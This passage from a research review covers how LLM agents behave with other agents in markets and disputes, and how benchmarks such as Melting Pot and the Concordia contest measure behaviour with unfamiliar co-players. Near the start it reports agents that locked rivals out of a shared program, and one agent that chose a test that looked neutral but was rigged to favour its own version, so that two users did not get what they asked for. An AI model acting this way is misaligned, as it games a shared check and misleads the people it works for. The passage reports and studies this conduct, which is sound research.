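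The models differed more in how they ended the dispute. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the dispute ended by force or didn't end. More capable models weren't always more restrained, as the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

A truce could also be bad for the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions of the program and keep the fastest. In one run, the agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Its version won and the other two agents gave up, so two of the three users did not get the program they had asked for.

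### Wrong motive or missing information?

Most of these failures had causes besides misjudging what another agent wanted. The agents in the maze shared a goal and had all the information between them, but failed to communicate it. The book traders knew too little about their own users. The restaurant customers' agents could have learned more by asking questions or waiting for other offers.

In the second-hand market, buyers often lacked the records that would have exposed a dishonest seller. They also confirmed some deals too early, and more information might not have prevented this. Researchers could separate these causes by showing some buyers the seller's true stock. If those buyers still confirmed purchases of goods the seller didn't have, missing information could not explain those purchases.

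The fight over the shared program is the clearest case of agents misjudging others' motives, but it began because they lacked information. Agents could make a truce once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions.

Anthropic argues that the models already understand that sources have their own interests, but often fail to act on this unless prompted. In Karten and colleagues' market, fake sellers earned less when buyers had instructions to check prices and reputations, which partly supports this claim. But reminding an agent to be suspicious may make it worse at group decisions, where it needs to believe the one colleague who knows something the rest don't.

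### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger models bargained better in Project Deal, and newer Claude models were better at spotting lies and ending disputes, but these results don't show that they resist every kind of manipulation. The scouts made false reports but didn't try persuasion or prompt injection, and the headline figures in BazaarBench measure how well models exploit others, not how well they resist exploitation. Even there, GPT-5.4 had the worst figure, not its successor, GPT-5.5. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o coped best with long lists, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning.

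Some of the 2025 results may already be out of date. The maze study used models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Anthropic's group-decision tests suggest that the gap between how well models perform alone and together has become much smaller for Mythos 5 but remains large for the other Claude models tested. Those tests used a different task, so they don't show how the newer models would do in the maze.

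The finding that the model matters more than the instructions has better support, because Project Swap repeated it under more controlled conditions, though again only with Claude. The size of the bias towards early offers is harder to apply to current models because it was measured in older ones. Bansal and colleagues also think the related harm from long lists may partly reflect the design of their market. They have released the simulator, so other researchers can repeat the test with newer models. Wang and colleagues have also released their saved markets, so researchers can give any new model the same 20 traders and compare the results.

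## How can behaviour with unknown co-players be measured?

Most tests with unknown co-players end in one number, the agent's average payoff over everyone it met. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 with cooperators and 0.2 with exploiters, while agent B scores 0.7 and 0.6. If a share c of the test co-players are cooperators, the averages are

A: 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

B: 0.7c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.6 + 0.1c.

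A ranks first only if c, the share of cooperators, is above two-thirds. With equal numbers of cooperators and exploiters, B wins by 0.65 to 0.55, but with 80% cooperators, A wins by 0.76 to 0.68. The ranking is therefore useful only to someone who expects roughly the same mix of co-players as in the test.

The mix of partners in a test can be accidental. *JaxAHT* gives every test partner equal weight, as is common in research on ad hoc teamwork. If a designer adds five near-copies of one cooperative partner, the share of cooperators rises although the test covers almost nothing new. Reporting scores for cooperators and exploiters separately keeps this share from affecting the results and lets users weight the scores by their own estimate of the mix.

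In an open environment, the mix of co-players may also depend on the agent, because exploiters have good reason to seek out A and leave B alone. If half of A's co-players are cooperators but 80% of B's are, A earns 0.55 and B earns 0.68.

### Separating the rules from the players

Each test scenario in Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules) with a separately chosen background population of co-players (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population, so a poor result points to the unfamiliar players rather than an unfamiliar map.

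Designers can also create new tests with less work, by training new co-players for an old game instead of writing a new game. The first version of Melting Pot had over 80 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 substrates. In most of them, the players' interests partly conflict.

In a visitor test, the agents under test are in the minority and often have to work out the conventions of the majority. In a resident test, they are in the majority, and the test measures whether their cooperation survives the presence of a few strangers. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company, which needs to test both cases because it doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

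A third test uses copies of one policy for all the players. In the game Clean Up, players earn rewards for picking berries but not for cleaning the river, and the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. An agent that only picks berries could do well as a visitor among players who clean, but a group made up only of its copies would soon have no berries to pick.

The main score counts only what the tested agents earn, so it would reward the berry picker for living off the others' work. Agapiou and colleagues could not use everyone's total earnings, because in a zero-sum game that total is always zero. They suggest also measuring the background players' earnings and how equally those earnings are shared, since both matter to anyone who has to live alongside the agent.

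Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with new co-players than agents trained to maximise their own individual reward.

### Known and unknown co-players

A low score in Melting Pot could mean that the agent is bad with strangers, or that these particular strangers are hard for anyone to play with. Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these explanations in *POSGGym*, a software library for planning and learning. For each of five games, they split 10 to 12 co-player policies into two groups. An agent received one group in advance, to train with or to use as its list of types, and was then tested with each group. The researchers then swapped the groups' roles and repeated the experiment, so a difference in difficulty between the groups couldn't explain the average result.

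Researchers compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning, several planners that search through possible futures, and a combination in which the trained policy guided the search. Every method that used the known group of co-players did worse with the unknown group.

As search time rose from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move, the performance of the planners and the combined method improved on average with known co-players, but levelled off or fell with unknown ones. Longer search gives a more exact response to the types on the agent's list, which doesn't help if the co-player isn't on it. The trained policy beat all the pure planners in both conditions, though training it took up to 48 hours.

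The pattern was similar in cooperative, competitive and mixed games. But each game had only one co-player, which kept the same policy throughout. Five or six policies are also a small sample of the unfamiliar co-players an agent might meet. Schwartz and colleagues expect that a larger or more varied training group could narrow the gap.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied Melting Pot's approach to agents that talk. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. In a contest held in late 2024, 25 teams submitted agents for five settings:

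- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times and co-players, including resident and visitor tests. Most of the co-players were willing to cooperate, but the organisers added some who weren't, to see whether the agents would adapt.

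Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as memory, instructions and any calculations. This stopped richer teams from buying an advantage, but it also meant the contest compared ways of using one model rather than different models.

The mean score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in each scenario, to 1, the best possible. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple baseline, called the rational agent. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of the following that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

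Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Teams could submit an agent every day and see its score, so a team that kept whatever changes raised it would gradually have fitted its agent to the practice co-players. Smith and colleagues accept that the results may reflect this overfitting more than any limit on how well language models can cooperate. The model also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and a low score caused by such text is weak evidence about cooperation.

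The score of 0.426 is a poor guide to current agents because they run on far more capable models. The organisers have released the scenarios and the entrants' code, so researchers could run the same agents on a newer model. If the baseline caught up with the best entries, the extra code was probably making up for a weak model. If the gap remained, the code would be adding something that a better model alone doesn't.

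*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, fifteen in all, though none newer than 2025. The models played ten games shown to them as images. It scored prediction and action separately, which helps to show why an agent fails. The best model correctly predicted other players' next moves 46.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a near-ideal agent scores 100, the best average payoff was 31.4. However, the models played against copies of themselves or conventional game-playing programs, and an agent can predict a move without knowing the motive behind it.

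### What the best response would have earned

The co-players in a Concordia scenario may make the best possible result unattainable. For example, a merchant can't get five coins from a customer who will never pay more than two. To allow for this, *JaxAHT* divides what the agent earns with each partner by what the best response to that partner would earn. An agent that earns 40 with a slow cook, when the best response would earn 50, scores 0.8. If it earns 120 with a fast cook, when the best response would earn 200, it scores 0.6.

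In most of these games, nobody can calculate the best response exactly. *JaxAHT* estimated the best possible payoff with each test partner by training a separate agent with each one, trying every trained agent with every partner, and taking the highest payoff for each partner. Some of the tested agents then earned more than this estimate. *JaxAHT* suggests that an agent trained with many partners picks up skills that are hard to learn from a single difficult one.

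If the estimate of what the best response would earn is too low, the scores are too high. If it is too low for only some partners, the ranking can change as well. For example, the best response might earn 100 with either of two partners, while the estimate for the harder one is only 50.

| Agent | Earns with easy partner | Earns with hard partner | True average score | Average score using the estimate |
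|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 0.625 | 0.90 |

*JaxAHT* raised its estimates to the highest payoff that any agent had earned with each partner. This removes scores above 1 but may not remove the error. In the example, it would raise the estimate for the hard partner to 55, and B would still score higher, 0.85 to 0.81.

Dividing by the best response's score also fails when a co-player may be hostile. In the trading game, the best response to the hostile seller is to decline, which earns 0, and a score can't be divided by 0. Regret still works because it is calculated by subtracting instead of dividing.

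### Ratings, votes and ability profiles

A contest also has to combine results from many scenarios into a ranking. Concordia's main method was Elo, the rating system used in chess. It gives each agent one number and predicts results from the difference between two agents' numbers. On the usual scale, an agent with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

A single rating for each agent can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get the same rating, which predicts an even chance in every match. Adding a second copy of C would then raise B's rating and lower A's, although neither plays differently.

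Voting methods treat each test as a voter that ranks the agents. Under Copeland's rule, an agent gets a point for each rival it beats in a majority of tests. The ranked pairs method accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. Voting doesn't require scores on comparable scales, but it ignores the size of a win. An agent that did slightly better than a rival in eight of 14 scenarios and lost everything in the other six would beat that rival in the vote. If those six scenarios were the ones with exploiters, choosing that agent would be dangerous.

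After Concordia's held-out scenarios, the five agents with the highest Elo ratings and the baseline played one another in a final. The table shows how each agent ranks under different methods.

| Agent | Elo, held-out scenarios | Copeland, held-out scenarios | Ranked pairs, held-out scenarios | Elo, final | Copeland, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
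| loss aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |

The agent megamind was first or joint first by all three ranking methods on the held-out scenarios. In the final it came last by Elo, below the baseline, and fourth by Copeland's rule. Changing the co-players affected this agent's rank more than changing the ranking method did. But the final had only six agents and the ratings have no margins of error, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

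An ability profile describes what an agent is good at instead of ranking it. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) produced profiles for an earlier contest based on Melting Pot, with 23 teams and 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made on an agent, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The paper used the scores to estimate how well each entry met seven of these demands, and a base rate, which stands in for any demand that a scenario doesn't make.

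An entry's expected score is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 at reciprocity. In a scenario with none of the demands, its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, it is 0.6 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.44.

The high-scoring entries stood out for their high base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that made none of these demands. Some were worse at reciprocity and following conventions than lower-scoring entries. The contest's organisers also reported that the winner had used hand-written rules for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no benefit, which the average scores didn't show.

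The profiles are less certain than the scores they come from. Tešić and colleagues dropped nine of the 16 labels, three because they duplicated others and six because scores weren't lower when the label was present. Some of the remaining labels apply to only a few scenarios. The model also doesn't account for differences between substrates, so an entry that seems bad at reciprocity may just be bad at a game that tests it. Smith and colleagues used the same method on the Concordia results and found that persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

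### Competitions with changing agents and tasks

The tests so far generally keep the same players for a whole game. MOASEI, an annual competition run by researchers from the OASYS project, was designed for environments that change. It uses a set of simulations called free-range-zoo. Patino (2026) contrasts these with standard frameworks, where the agents and tasks are fixed.

Eleven teams registered in 2025 and four submitted an entry. Three of those four entered the wildfire track, where firefighters leave to refill and new fires appear. The table shows their average rewards in the three test set-ups. The third set-up was much more open than the first.

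| Policy | First set-up | Second set-up | Third set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 |
| Convolutional network | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 |
| Graph network | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 |
| Policy revised by a language model | 3.75 | 3.97 | Crashed |

The two neural networks tied for first place, but neither was significantly better than the simple rule in the first row. The language model in the last entry rewrote the policy between runs after reviewing the results, rather than fighting fires itself. Patino and colleagues call this an early success, which seems too generous because the entry did worse than the simple rule in two set-ups and crashed in the third. The crash may have been an ordinary software fault, so it isn't good evidence that openness makes this approach fail.

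The fourth entry won the network-defence track with 1,516 points. A rule that always patched the least damaged machine scored 1,374, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In 2026 eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, for the ride-sharing track. The entry planned the drivers' routes and replanned whenever a new passenger appeared. Over 213 episodes it completed an average of 13.62 rides, compared with 15.38 for the best greedy baseline. Patino and colleagues also report that the entry's passengers waited slightly less time for a car but spent nearly three times as long in it.

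Five entries in two years are too few to show which methods suit open environments. The competition also has no estimate of what the best response would earn, so it is unclear whether the simple rules are close to the best possible play or the entries were weak.

### Turnover, hidden motives and adversaries together

None of these tests combines all the main difficulties of dealing with strangers in an open environment.

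| Test | Players come and go during a game | Agent has to work out motives | Adversaries adapt to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | No | Often | Only by reacting during a game |
| Concordia contest | No | In some scenarios | Only by reacting during a conversation |
| POSGGym experiments | No | No, only which policy it faces | No |
| MOASEI | Yes | No | No, attackers follow set rules |

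Some of the market experiments described earlier come closer. In Karten and colleagues' used-car market, dishonest sellers returned under new names but followed a fixed scheme, and Ng and Shen tried several attacks on their market. But both experiments were small, and neither was designed as a standard test with held-out co-players.

A fuller test could also use a market. Some sellers would need to behave identically until the stakes rose, as the reliable seller and the patient cheat do, because otherwise an agent could pass by counting how often each seller cheated. The market should also include honest but clumsy sellers, so that an agent loses money if it stops buying from any seller after one missing parcel.

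Tests should vary seller turnover, identity rules and the share of hostile sellers independently. Two turnover rates, two identity rules and three shares of hostile sellers would make 12 markets. Publishing all 12 results would show whether an agent does well only when sellers stay for a long time and can't change their names.

The designers would also have to train new adversaries against each agent, because a fixed set can make an agent look safer than it is, as happened with the defended Go programs. They should report how many practice games each adversary had, since a longer search might have found a worse weakness.

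To find out why an agent fails, the designers could tell some copies of it each seller's true motive. If this raised the agent's score from 0.5 to 0.9, most of its losses would have come from not knowing the sellers' motives. If the score barely changed, the agent would have a different problem, such as failing to act on what it knows.

Training attackers for each agent makes the results harder to compare, because no two agents face the same opponents. A common set of co-players solves that problem, but if it is public, developers can fit their agents to it, as seems to have happened with Concordia's practice scenarios. A good test would therefore need both specially trained attackers and a secret common set that the organisers replace from time to time. With 10,000 practice games in each of the 12 markets, such a test would require 120,000 games per entry, which is manageable for small neural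 networks in a simple simulation but expensive for language models that hold a conversation before every deal.
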